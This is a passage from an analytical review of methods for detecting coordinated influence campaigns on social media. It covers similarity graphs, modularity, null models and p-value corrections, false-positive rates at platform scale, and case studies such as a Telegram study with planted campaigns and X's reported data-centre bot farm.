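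This does not prove that no states cooperate. Some campaigns were tiny, with 29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh, and a test on so few accounts can miss a real effect. A few cooperating accounts in a campaign of thousands would also hardly change its distribution of scores. Pantè and colleagues note that they chose the controls by hashtag, which sometimes made the comparison too broad or too narrow. But the burden of proof lies with those who claim a conspiracy between states, and the evidence for one disappeared once the campaigns were compared with ordinary people.

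### Campaigns planted among real Telegram channels

Newsrooms and channels that relay their reports look alike because they cover the same events. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the extent of this problem on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. The study collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, which included the June war between Iran and Israel. Half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original post, and a tenth within about two minutes, so a time window of a few minutes would flag plenty of ordinary forwarding.

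They then added their own campaigns to the data, without posting anything to Telegram. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, and each channel borrowed the style of a real one. Every day a channel published ten ordinary posts, which a language model wrote in response to that day's real headlines, and usually four posts that pushed the campaign's message. All the messages were fictional, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers made 20 kinds of campaign by varying the wording, timing, size, links, period and number of messages. In the hardest kind, every channel restated the claim in the style it had borrowed.

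They tested five detectors. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What connects two channels | Campaigns it found | Campaigns it missed or found less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour | Copied posts (1.00) | Reworded posts (0.36–0.53) |
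| Shared links | The same web address within an hour | Posts with a link (1.00) | Posts without one (0.48–0.51) |
| Synchrony | Posting in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity predicts | Posts within five minutes of each other (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar words | Nearly the same wording within six hours | Copied posts (1.00) | Reworded posts from only five channels (0.63) |
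| Similar meaning | Nearly the same meaning within six hours, in English or Russian | Every campaign with four messages a day (1.00) | Campaigns with one message a day (0.87–0.94) |

An operator with a language model can easily defeat the first three detectors by rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link. The detector based on meaning still worked against these tactics, and against campaigns that mixed two languages. Only the number of messages affected its performance much.

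None of these detectors maximises modularity. The results therefore bear on the weights that an analyst might feed into modularity, and not on the search for groups. The detectors that compare the content of posts count the matching posts $c_{ij}$ of two channels and divide by the geometric mean of their numbers of original posts, $n_i$ and $n_j$:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

A channel's score is the sum of its five heaviest links. Before the researchers added the division, large news channels ranked above the planted campaigns. A simplified example shows why, and why quiet campaigns remain hard to find. Suppose two news channels each publish 2,000 posts in a fortnight, of which 200 match. Two campaign channels with four campaign messages a day each publish 196 posts, of which 56 match. With one campaign message a day, they each publish 154 posts, of which 14 match.

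| Pair of channels | Matching posts | Weight after division |
|---|---|---|
| Two news channels | 200 | 0.10 |
| Two channels in a loud campaign | 56 | 0.29 |
| Two channels in a quiet campaign | 14 | 0.09 |

Division moves the loud campaign to the top of the ranking but leaves the quiet campaign's pair just below the news channels, so any threshold low enough to flag that pair also flags the news channels.

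Results on the real data were similar. For campaigns with four messages a day, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels. In the quietest campaign, ten channels each restated a vague claim once a day in their own voice, and catching 80% of them meant flagging 16.6% of the real channels. With up to 195 real channels in the data, that is about 32 wrongly flagged channels for eight correct ones. The ten channels ranked most suspicious usually included no campaign channels.

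### Which communities the errors fall on

The 16.6% is an average over communities with very different rates. The detector flagged 30% of the channels that the researchers classed as alternative geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran and 16% of the pro-Russian ones. It flagged 29% of the aggregators that compile public reports about the war, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the differences to how similar the posts within each community are, because aggregators relay the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets repeat one another.

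It would be easy to conclude that such detectors are biased towards Israel, but the detector based on similar words gave almost the opposite result during the war:

| Real channels wrongly flagged | Similar meaning, quietest campaign | Similar words, during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Aggregators | 29% | 56% |

Only eight channels were Israeli, so 62.5% means five of them, and the researchers warn that rates for such small groups are only indicative. Still, which side of the war looked like a propaganda network depended on the choice of detector and period. Someone who ran only one of these tests and published the list of flagged channels would be making a political accusation, probably without realising it.

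The researchers know which channels they planted, but they can't be sure the real ones were all independent. Their data included 14 Russian state outlets and officials and four Iranian state outlets, and some of these may well follow common instructions. If so, a few of the channels counted as false positives were correct detections, and the false positive rate is somewhat lower than 16.6%. This is a weaker explanation for aggregators, which can quote the same agency without being told to.

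### When ordinary posts come from one model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram. In it, 100 agents run by a single language model each imitated a real channel, using that channel's earlier posts as examples. Another 20 channels, all state media or officials, replayed their real messages. The agents read recent posts and decided what to write and forward. Nobody told them about the war, yet their daily volume of posts about it had a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume.

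When the researchers planted campaigns in this simulated world, every detector failed. The detector based on meaning, which had found the same kind of reworded campaign perfectly among the real channels, scored about 0.6 here, barely better than guessing. Catching 80% of the campaign meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels. This was partly because the planted channels now mixed their messages with about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, but mostly because the ordinary agents wrote so much alike. With no campaign present, the median channel's score for similar meaning was 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times the 0.14 on the real Telegram.

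In the runs where agents could see a reworded campaign's posts, 15 ordinary agents restated its message in their own posts within a day. The detector flagged 11 of those 15 (73%), compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. People persuaded by a campaign are thus more likely than others to be listed as its members, even though they have only believed its claims and repeated them.

It is hard to say how well the simulation predicts what happens on real platforms. A simple classifier could tell its posts from real ones 96% of the time (in the same sense as the scores above), and its agents wrote about the conflict twice as often as the real channels did. Real users also use many different models and edit the output. Still, it is plausible that as more ordinary users let a language model write their posts, similar wording and meaning will become weaker evidence that accounts belong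 together, and weights built from them will connect more strangers.

### Two hundred accounts and a national debate

A correct finding about a small group can also turn into a false claim about a large one. On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected was Chinese. It said 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy in the United States, arguing that data centres strain the electricity grid and raise household bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) notes that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

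X had described what the accounts "could" do. The next day, Axios reported the announcement under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), which presented the possible effect as a real one. But the article itself gives good reasons to doubt the headline. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. A YouGov survey found that 47% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 24% thought they were good. Real people were also filling local council meetings to object.

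Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then looked for the accounts by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). He found 90 posts from at least 59 accounts, each of which had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Nobody had engaged with any of the accounts, and Linvill said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers."

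The dates support him, since all 90 posts are from January and opposition in the University of Pennsylvania's surveys rose by 12 points between February or March and August. Linvill's search covered only one hashtag and fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so the others may have been more effective. But those 140 or so accounts would have to be extraordinarily effective to explain the views of most of the country.

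A similar case came earlier, in June, when OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose operators posed as Americans and wrote posts against data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that the operators tried to "covertly insert themselves into an ongoing American debate", and the debate was indeed already under way without them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), the campaign had little reach, and independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. In other cases, Graphika has also seen influential real people start an argument and fake accounts join it later.

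A similarity graph could easily make ordinary residents look like part of a coordinated campaign. Nobody replied to Linvill's 59 accounts or reposted them, so they would have almost no links to real people in an interaction graph. They could have many in a similarity graph of shared web addresses, because most of their posts were links. Several led to local news about an electricity auction held by the grid operator PJM, in which prices had reached the maximum allowed. Residents worried about their bills had good reason to share the same articles. If 5,000 of them had done so, the accounts could have ended up in one dense community with the residents and made up about 1% of it.

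## Correcting for active accounts and popular content

Some of the overlap between uncoordinated accounts is predictable, so analysts can allow for it before they look for groups. Two very active accounts will have some posts in common because they repost so much. Two accounts that repost the week's most popular posts will also overlap, because so many accounts repost them.

Cimini, Carra and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If account i reposted $a_i$ posts, post t attracted $n_t$ reposts, and there were T reposts in all, then two accounts that choose independently should have about

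$$\frac{a_i a_j}{T^2}\sum_t n_t^2$$

posts in common, provided that each account reposts only a small share of what is available. For example, suppose there are 10,000 posts, and compare a world where all are equally popular with one where 500 hits attract half of all reposts:

| Reposts by each account | Expected in common, equal popularity | Expected in common, 500 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
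| 200 | 4 | 21 |

Suppose two pairs of accounts in the world with hits each share ten posts. In the first pair, each account made 50 reposts, and an overlap that large would arise by chance about once in a million pairs. In the second, each account made 200 reposts, and independent accounts would share about 20 posts on average. A graph that counts shared posts gives both pairs a link of weight 10.

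### What modularity's own correction misses

Modularity subtracts an expected weight for every pair of accounts, but this does not fully correct for active accounts. It calculates that weight from the accounts' strengths in the finished graph, which no longer records who used which item. The calculation also assumes that links form independently. In the earlier example, 200 strangers who shared the same article made 200 separate choices, which produced 19,900 links. Modularity counts these links as 19,900 separate coincidences.

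Arthur (2019), in *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks*, proposed a score that rewires the table first and builds the graph afterwards. In the notation above, it is

$$Q_P=\sum_{c_i=c_j}\Bigl(\frac{A_{ij}}{2m}-\frac{a_i a_j}{T^2}\Bigr)$$

where $2m$ also counts each account's overlap with itself. The expected weight now depends on how many items an account used, not on how many links those items happened to produce.

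This null model is better, but it doesn't remove the strangers. The article has 200 readers in every rewired copy of the table, but a different 200 each time. Any particular pair is rarely among them, so the pair's expected weight is close to zero, while its actual weight is 1. The search therefore groups the 200 people who read the article. Arthur ran Louvain with both scores on four real networks, such as scientists linked by joint papers, and the two partitions of each network were similar (0.87 to 1, where 1 means identical). Changing the null model inside the score therefore made little difference. To remove accidental links, an analyst has to test how unusual each pair's overlap is.

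### Shuffling the table

Few researchers have done this. Mannocci and colleagues observe that the field lacks well-defined null models and that analysts mostly choose their similarity cut-offs arbitrarily. The method that Silva and colleagues published in October 2026 is an attempt to fill the gap. It has six steps:

1. Choose the signals. They used reposted posts, hashtags and web links, and dropped accounts with too little activity.
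2. For each signal, make a table of how often each account used each item.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of accounts, using the IDF-weighted cosine described earlier.
4. Find out how similar each pair would be by chance, and turn the comparison into a p-value.
5. Combine the p-values of the three signals for each pair.
6. Combine the results over all of an account's partners, and rank the accounts.

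For step 4, the table can be written as a long list in which each row records one use of one item by one account. Shuffling the item column but not the account column randomizes which accounts used which items, while keeping each account's number of uses and each item's popularity the same.

Repeating the full shuffle for every comparison would take too long, so the researchers approximate it. For each combination of activity levels, they draw random items for two imaginary accounts 100,000 times, with popular items more likely to come up, and record the similarity each time. If β of the draws are at least as similar as the real pair, then

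$$p=\frac{1+\beta}{1+100{,}000}$$

The smallest possible value is about 0.00001.

The correction matters because very active accounts can look similar by chance. For hashtags in a Cuban campaign, pairs of accounts that each used hashtags ten times had a median similarity of about 0.2 by chance. At 500 uses each, the median was above 0.9. The cosine does not prevent this, because accounts that each pick 500 hashtags at random all end up with rows close to the overall popularity of the hashtags.

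Silva and colleagues compare two real pairs of accounts, each with a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair has a p-value below 0.01, so fewer than one random pair in a hundred would be as similar. The more active pair has a p-value above 0.9, so it is less similar than most random pairs. A fixed similarity cut-off would treat both pairs the same way.

The researchers go too far in calling the less active pair likely to be coordinated. The p-value shows only that activity and popularity poorly explain the overlap. In a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, which is no more than chance alone would produce.

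### From pairs to accounts

There are two rules for combining the signals. One takes the smallest p-value, and the other multiplies them:

| Pair | Reposts | Hashtags | Web links | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Y | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Y is more suspicious by the smallest value and X by the product. Multiplying suits a campaign that leaves faint traces in several places.

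An account's score can be the smallest value among its partners, the product of all its partners' values, the number of partners with values below a cut-off, or its eigenvector centrality among those partners. Combining these four rules for partners with the two rules for signals gives eight variants.

The products are useful only for ranking accounts, and the researchers warn that they are not calibrated p-values. The researchers also acknowledge that neither the signals nor the partners are independent. One post can contain both a hashtag and a link, so multiplying may count the same act twice, and a campaign account's partners all provide much the same evidence. The products are also not corrected for the number of tests, which the next section discusses.

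Multiplying p-values over an account's partners can also bias the score toward active accounts again. No p-value exceeds 1, so an extra partner can lower the product but never raise it. A busy person who has something in common with 1,000 others, at an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 each, gets a score of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A campaign account with five partners at the minimum p-value of 0.00001 gets 10⁻²⁵, so it ranks as far less suspicious.

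### Results on nine operations

Silva and colleagues tested the variants on nine labelled information operations from six states. The data covered about 152,000 accounts, of which about 10,000 belonged to the operations. The others were ordinary users who had posted on related topics at around the same time. Only 9,972 accounts were active enough to pass the filters for at least one signal. That was half of the campaign accounts but only 3.5% of the ordinary ones, so the method gives no verdict on most accounts, and the accounts it does rank are about half campaign accounts. (The next section covers the limits of such labelled data.)

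The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random campaign account ranks as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. The Telegram study also used this measure. Both variants below multiply the p-values of the three signals. Numbers after a country's name distinguish separate datasets.

| Operation | Campaign accounts ranked | Ordinary accounts ranked | AUC, product over all partners | AUC, strongest partner only |
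|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.75** | **0.72** |

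The product over all partners had the best mean of the eight variants, but results varied far more between operations than between variants. An analyst facing an unknown campaign can't tell whether it will resemble Venezuela 1 or Iran 6.

On the Iran 6 dataset, the variant that was best on average did worse than guessing, ranking ordinary accounts as more suspicious than campaign accounts about two thirds of the time. Using only each account's strongest partner gave 0.56. The ordinary accounts therefore did not have more striking single partners than the campaign accounts, but they probably had more partners, as one would expect of 700 people discussing the same subject.

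Some of the limitations the researchers list could cause the method to miss campaigns. It ignores when accounts acted, so posting in the same minute counts no more than posting in the same month. It also estimates popularity from data that include the campaign. In the Emirati dataset, 86% of the ranked accounts belonged to the operation, so a hashtag that only those accounts pushed would look popular, and sharing it would look ordinary.

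The shuffle can also make innocent people look coordinated, because it keeps activity and popularity but not interests. It compares a football fan with somebody who picks hashtags from the whole platform. Suppose that the 10,000 posts in the first example divide evenly into ten subjects, each with 50 of the hits, and that everybody reposts only one subject. Two strangers who follow the same subject and repost 50 posts each will have about 13 in common. The expected number under the null model is still 1.3, and the chance of 13 or more under that model is below one in a hundred million.

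### Earlier filters

Statistical filters for weighted graphs are much older than this method. The backbone filter that Nizzoli and colleagues applied to British election tweets comes from Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*. For a link of weight w that belongs to an account with strength k and d links, the probability worked out in the earlier example is, in general,

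$$\alpha=\Bigl(1-\frac{w}{k}\Bigr)^{d-1}$$

The filter keeps the link if α is below a chosen level for either of the two accounts. On a network of American airports with links weighted by passengers, the filter kept 17% of the links and 83% of the traffic at a level of 0.05.

The filter works less well on similarity graphs. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*, point out that it does not distinguish between items, so ten shared popular items count the same as ten shared obscure ones unless the analyst has weighted them beforehand. The filter also depends on contrast between the weights of an account's links. If 20 campaign accounts are linked only to each other, all with the same weight, α is (1 − 1/19)¹⁸, or 0.38, for every link, and the filter removes all of the campaign's links. The links survive only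 if the accounts also have many lighter links to outsiders.

Another family of filters tests each pair against random versions of the original table, as Silva and colleagues do. A projection is a graph of accounts derived from a two-sided, or bipartite, network of accounts and items. These filters produce a validated projection, which keeps only the links that are unlikely under the null model. *The Statistical Physics of Real-World Networks*, a 2018 review, recommends null models that preserve information about both sides. *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) used a version of this approach to keep only the retweeting relationships that users' activity and the virality of posts could not explain.

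The choice of null model can change which links count as significant. Neal and colleagues compared a model that preserves activity and popularity exactly, which requires slow simulation, with a much faster one that preserves them only on average. In data on 100 firms, 26 had offices in both Milan and Paris. The exact model gave this overlap a p-value of 0.0033, and the faster one gave 0.0275, so with a cut-off of 0.025 only the exact model links the two cities. Cimini and colleagues found that the number of links that pass the same cut-off can differ tenfold between such models.

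Silva and colleagues' method belongs to this family, and its shuffle also preserves popularity only on average. The method adds ways to count repeated use of an item and to combine several signals.

### Similarity by compression

Loru, Di Marco and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, measure similarity without a null model. They write each account's activity as a string of text, for instance the identifiers of all the posts it reposted, in order. They then compress the strings with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, which saves space by storing repeated passages only once. If C(x) is the compressed length of string x, the distance between two accounts is

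$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

where xy is the two strings joined together. If each string compresses to 1,000 bytes and the joined string to 1,100, the distance is 0.1 and the link between the accounts has a weight of 0.9.

The same procedure works for reposts, text in any language and posting rhythms. In a labelled dataset on a Honduran operation, the researchers flagged every account with at least one link at a distance below 0.3. The F1 score, which averages precision with the share of campaign accounts found, was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for an earlier method. The researchers chose the 0.3 cut-off by testing values on the labelled accounts, although any value from 0.2 to 0.6 gave an F1 score above 0.82.

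The method doesn't adjust for popularity, since a popular post's identifier takes up as much of the string as an obscure post's. One cluster in a set of Italian Twitter accounts contained both bots and humans, and the researchers suggest that both had retweeted similar accounts or posts. They still advise analysts to inspect the clusters by hand. The results don't show whether compression or shuffling works better, because the two studies used different data and measures.

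### Modularity on a corrected graph

Silva and colleagues' method ranks accounts but does not group them, so a list of the most suspicious accounts may mix several campaigns and doesn't show who acted with whom. For future work, they suggest community detection on a graph weighted by p-values.

An analyst who tried this would first have to convert the p-values so that stronger evidence gives a larger weight. The natural choice is $w=-\log_{10}p$, which turns 0.00001 into 5, 0.01 into 2 and 1 into 0. Adding these weights across signals is equivalent to multiplying the p-values, so the signals share a common scale, unlike the raw counts in Weber and Neumann's election data.

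With this correction, links that come only from heavy posting or popular posts would weigh almost nothing, so the 200 strangers with one article in common would no longer form a cluster. Reducing the weight from innocent links would also lower the resolution limit, making a small campaign more likely to stay separate from its targets.

But a search for the best partition would still find groups among links that arise by chance. If 1,000 accounts act independently, about 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs will have a p-value below 0.01. Keeping those links gives each account ten on average, and the best partition of a random graph that sparse has a modularity of about 0.31. A stricter cut-off of 0.001 leaves about one link per account, which pushes the modularity towards 1.

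The weights could also mislead, because a p-value measures how surprising an overlap is rather than how large it is. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language coordination on Japanese-language X, met this problem when looking for outsiders who amplified a set of coordinated accounts. Those accounts received 1.83% of everyone else's reposts. An outsider who made 10,000 reposts, 2.3% of them from the coordinated accounts, would easily pass a significance test, although the difference is trivial. The study therefore also required that at least half of an account's actions be directed at the coordinated group. A similarity graph would need a comparable minimum.

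Groups with shared interests would remain too. *Swinging in the States* (2023), a study of disinformation around a US presidential election, linked verified Twitter users only if they had significantly more retweeters in common than expected by chance, then ran Louvain. It found two main communities, presumably the two political camps.

The correction could make false positives more likely among the residents who objected to data centres. Few people outside the area would share local articles about an electricity auction, so two residents who both shared several of them would have a very low p-value and a heavy link. The 59 suspected Chinese accounts that Linvill found had posted only two or three times each, so the ten-post minimum would exclude them and leave a cluster made up entirely of residents.

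## False positives at platform scale, and how a cluster is checked

A detector with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because nearly all the accounts on a platform are innocent. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 100,000 of which belong to campaigns, and a detector catches 80% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 80,000 accounts correctly and 999,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 7%.

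In general, if π is the base rate, r the share of campaign accounts that the detector catches and f the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Catching more campaign accounts barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 100,000 but still wrongly flagged 1% of other accounts would have a precision of 9%. With about 80,000 campaign accounts caught, 90% precision allows about 8,900 wrong flags among the 99.9 million other accounts. The error rate f would have to be below about 0.009%, or roughly one innocent account in 11,000.

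The same detector can look excellent in a test that contains many campaign accounts:

| Share of examined accounts that belong to campaigns | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5.6% | 83% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

The first row is close to the mix of accounts that Silva and colleagues ranked, and the second is the mix in Pantè and colleagues' data. A published precision is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform unless the reader also knows the base rate in the test.

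Analysts can raise the base rate by narrowing the search. If they examine only accounts that posted about one election, and 1% of those belong to campaigns, the precision rises to 45%. Filtering out weak links has a similar effect. In the retweet layer of a Russian operation that Mannocci and colleagues studied, this removed 82% of the ordinary accounts but also 41% of the campaign accounts, so the ratio of campaign accounts to ordinary ones roughly tripled.

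### Half a trillion pairs

Similarity graphs make the problem worse because the analyst tests pairs of accounts, and a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the analyst flags pairs whose overlap would arise by chance only once in 100,000 cases, about 5 million innocent pairs will qualify. A campaign of 100 accounts has only 4,950 pairs, so even if the analyst flags all of them, they make up about 0.1% of the flagged pairs.

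The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Pantè and colleagues applied it to their 197 tests for coordination between states. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about ten false alarms in that many tests. The correction lowers the threshold to about 0.00025. It did not change their conclusion, because the smallest p-value they list is 0.39, which is not significant even at 0.05.

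For 500 billion pairs, the corrected threshold is 10⁻¹³. The shuffling method of Silva and colleagues can't reach this for a single kind of behaviour, because 100,000 random draws can't give a p-value below about 0.00001. Reaching 10⁻¹³ would take about ten trillion draws for each combination of activity levels. If reposts, hashtags and web links were independent, a pair with the minimum p-value for all three would be a one-in-10¹⁵ event, but they are not independent.

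### When a group is better evidence than a pair

Chance links rarely form tight groups. If the 5 million chance links among a million accounts fell independently, we would expect about 170 sets of three accounts with every pair linked, but only about 0.00000004 such sets of four. Four accounts that are all linked to each other are therefore much stronger evidence against chance than any one of their links.

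This holds only for independent links. The 200 strangers who read the same article are also all linked to each other, but the article caused all of those links. A fully linked group shows that its members have something in common, which could be an operator or a newspaper.

The rule for flagging a cluster also affects the number of false positives. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary accounts, and the analyst flags every cluster that contains a flagged account. A fan community of 200 people then has an 87% chance of being flagged, in which case all 200 become false positives.

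If the analyst instead requires that at least 10% of a cluster's members be flagged, the rule would almost never flag the fans' cluster. The detector would flag about two of the fans on average, and the chance of it flagging 20 or more is below one in a trillion. A campaign of 200 accounts would have about 160 flagged members, so the group evidence makes errors much rarer here. But the rule would miss the campaign of 50 that modularity merged into a community of 10,000, because the detector would flag about 40 campaign accounts and 100 ordinary people, or 1.4% of the community.

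The calculation for the fans assumes that the detector's errors are independent. Errors within a community are often correlated, as the uneven error rates among the Telegram channels showed. When errors are concentrated in certain communities, the 10% rule wrongly flags those communities.

### Labels from takedowns

To measure error rates, researchers need accounts whose status they know. Most use data from Twitter, which suspended accounts it attributed to state-backed campaigns and published their posts. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) counts more than 141 such datasets from 21 countries, containing every tweet the accounts had ever sent.

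The takedown data contain no ordinary users. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) adds 303,000 control accounts for 26 campaigns. Each control account had used the same hashtag as a campaign account on the same date, which makes the controls a fairer comparison than random users. The dataset includes up to 100 of each control account's posts from that day.

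These datasets have become the field's standard test. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, from October 2026, still uses all 26, and several of the studies discussed earlier use some of them. Their gaps therefore affect much of what researchers know about detection:

- **They don't record who worked with whom.** As Silva and colleagues note, a label says that an account belonged to an operation but doesn't name its partners. Even the boundaries between operations are uncertain. Seckin and colleagues found that Twitter's own documentation would justify merging some of the datasets, such as the two from Venezuela, but kept them separate.
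- **They leave out operations that Twitter never caught.** A method that finds such an operation among the controls loses points for it. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a spammer promoting cryptocurrency whose accounts enter the control group through the hashtag #crypto. The test would count them as false positives, although they are coordinated.
- **They favour campaigns that platforms can already detect.** If Twitter's investigators relied on shared devices or repetitive posts, the labelled accounts will tend to have those features. A method can score well on them and still miss a more careful operator.
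- **The records are uneven.** Campaign accounts have complete histories, sometimes covering years, while a control account's record often covers a few days. Longer histories give accounts more chances to overlap, so a method may partly be detecting the length of the record.
- **They are old.** The campaigns predate ChatGPT, so they offer little evidence about AI-driven accounts.

The second gap makes detectors look worse than they are, while the third and fourth tend to make them look better. Nobody can tell from the data which effect is larger.

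Researchers who plant their own campaigns know which accounts belong together, but they also decide how the innocent accounts behave. Iannucci and colleagues simulated six coordinated accounts among 40 authentic ones, and their method separated the two groups almost perfectly. But the authentic accounts acted at random times, independently of one another, which made them much easier to tell from coordinated accounts than fans who react to the same event.

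### How Louvain and Leiden groups score

Ogogo's (2026) master's thesis from Tallinn, *Comparative Analysis of Graph-Based Methods for Detecting Coordinated Cryptocurrency Scam Networks*, tested Louvain groups on 5,000 accounts from TwiBot-22, a collection of a million Twitter accounts labelled as bot or human. Only 313 follow links joined the sampled accounts. Louvain returned 4,727 communities with a modularity of 0.87, but nearly all of them contained only one account.

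A classifier that knew only each account's community had an AUC of 0.483 at telling bots from humans, slightly worse than guessing. One that used eleven features of the accounts' tweets, such as their average length, reached 0.691. (The thesis captions the table with these scores as synthetic data, but its abstract and discussion attribute them to the real sample.)

Ogogo then generated a graph about 58 times denser, in which 65% of links joined accounts of the same kind. Louvain found 22 communities in it with a modularity of only 0.34, yet methods that used the links now far outperformed the one that used only tweets. Modularity was much higher for the earlier, sparse sample, where the groups were useless. This is a student project on a small sample, and its labels concern automation, not coordination, so it provides little evidence of how well Louvain finds campaigns, but it illustrates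 how misleading a high score can be for a sparse sample.

Iannucci and colleagues provide a much stronger test, on all 26 takedown datasets. For each method, they picked the group that best matched the campaign by F1 score. The table shows six of the datasets. Louvain ran on a graph linking accounts that used the same hashtag within five minutes, and Leiden ran on the graph Iannucci and colleagues built, which includes four kinds of behaviour.

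| Operation | Campaign accounts | Louvain: precision of best group | Louvain: share of campaign in it | Leiden: precision of best group | Leiden: share of campaign in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 31 | 0.86 | 58% | 1.00 | 55% |
| Venezuela 2 | 33 | 0.31 | 55% | 0.65 | 33% |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 0.95 | 34% | 1.00 | 9% |
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 0.99 | 23% | 1.00 | 7% |
| China 2 | 191 | 0.90 | 5% | 1.00 | 3% |
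| United Arab Emirates | 3,658 | 1.00 | 14% | 1.00 | 3% |

The best groups are mostly pure but incomplete. In the Emirati operation, Leiden's best group contained no ordinary accounts but only 3% of the campaign's accounts. An investigator who started from that group would have found about 110 accounts and needed other evidence to connect them to the remaining 3,500.

These figures flatter the methods, because the researchers used the labels to choose the best group. An analyst has no labels and must find that group among all the others. Iannucci and colleagues also report a measure that covers every group, called weighted precision:

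$$WP=\frac{\sum_k t_k\,(t_k/n_k)}{\sum_k t_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the size of group k and $t_k$ is the number of campaign accounts in it, and the sums leave out groups of one. Suppose that one group has 90 campaign accounts among 100 members and another has 10 among 1,000. The result is 0.81, because most of the campaign is in the first group. Adding 500 groups of innocent people would not change it, since their $t_k$ is zero. The researchers designed the measure this way because a method shouldn't be penalized for dividing ordinary users into groups. As a result, the measure doesn't count the innocent groups that an analyst would have to examine and rule out.

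Louvain can return hundreds of communities to check. When Panayiotou and colleagues ran it on a Chinese operation with one-day windows, each run returned an average of 576 communities from a dataset of about 43,000 accounts. Starting with the most tightly linked communities does not reliably help, because the researchers found that how heavily a community's members were linked was largely unrelated to its share of campaign accounts. In a campaign run from Egypt and the Emirates, the largest community in one-minute windows consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts for most of the period, but its links were so weak that ranking communities by density would have put it far down the list.

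Even in data where campaigns did form groups, a group's density was only weakly related to whether it was part of a campaign, which is a serious problem for using modularity to find campaigns. The data cover only reposts, though, and other kinds of behaviour might give a better ranking.

### Evidence from outside the graph

The graph doesn't show which clusters are more likely to be campaigns, so an investigator needs evidence from outside it. That evidence is useful to the extent that it is more common among campaign accounts than among the innocent accounts that the first detector flagged.

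In the platform example, the first detector flags 80,000 campaign accounts and 999,000 innocent ones. If a second test also catches 80% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, independently of the first, precision rises from 7% to 86%. But a second test that also measures synchronized behaviour will tend to flag the same fans and activists. If it flags half of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged, precision rises only to 11%. Three graphs of reposts, hashtags and links may therefore add less than one test based on a different kind of evidence.

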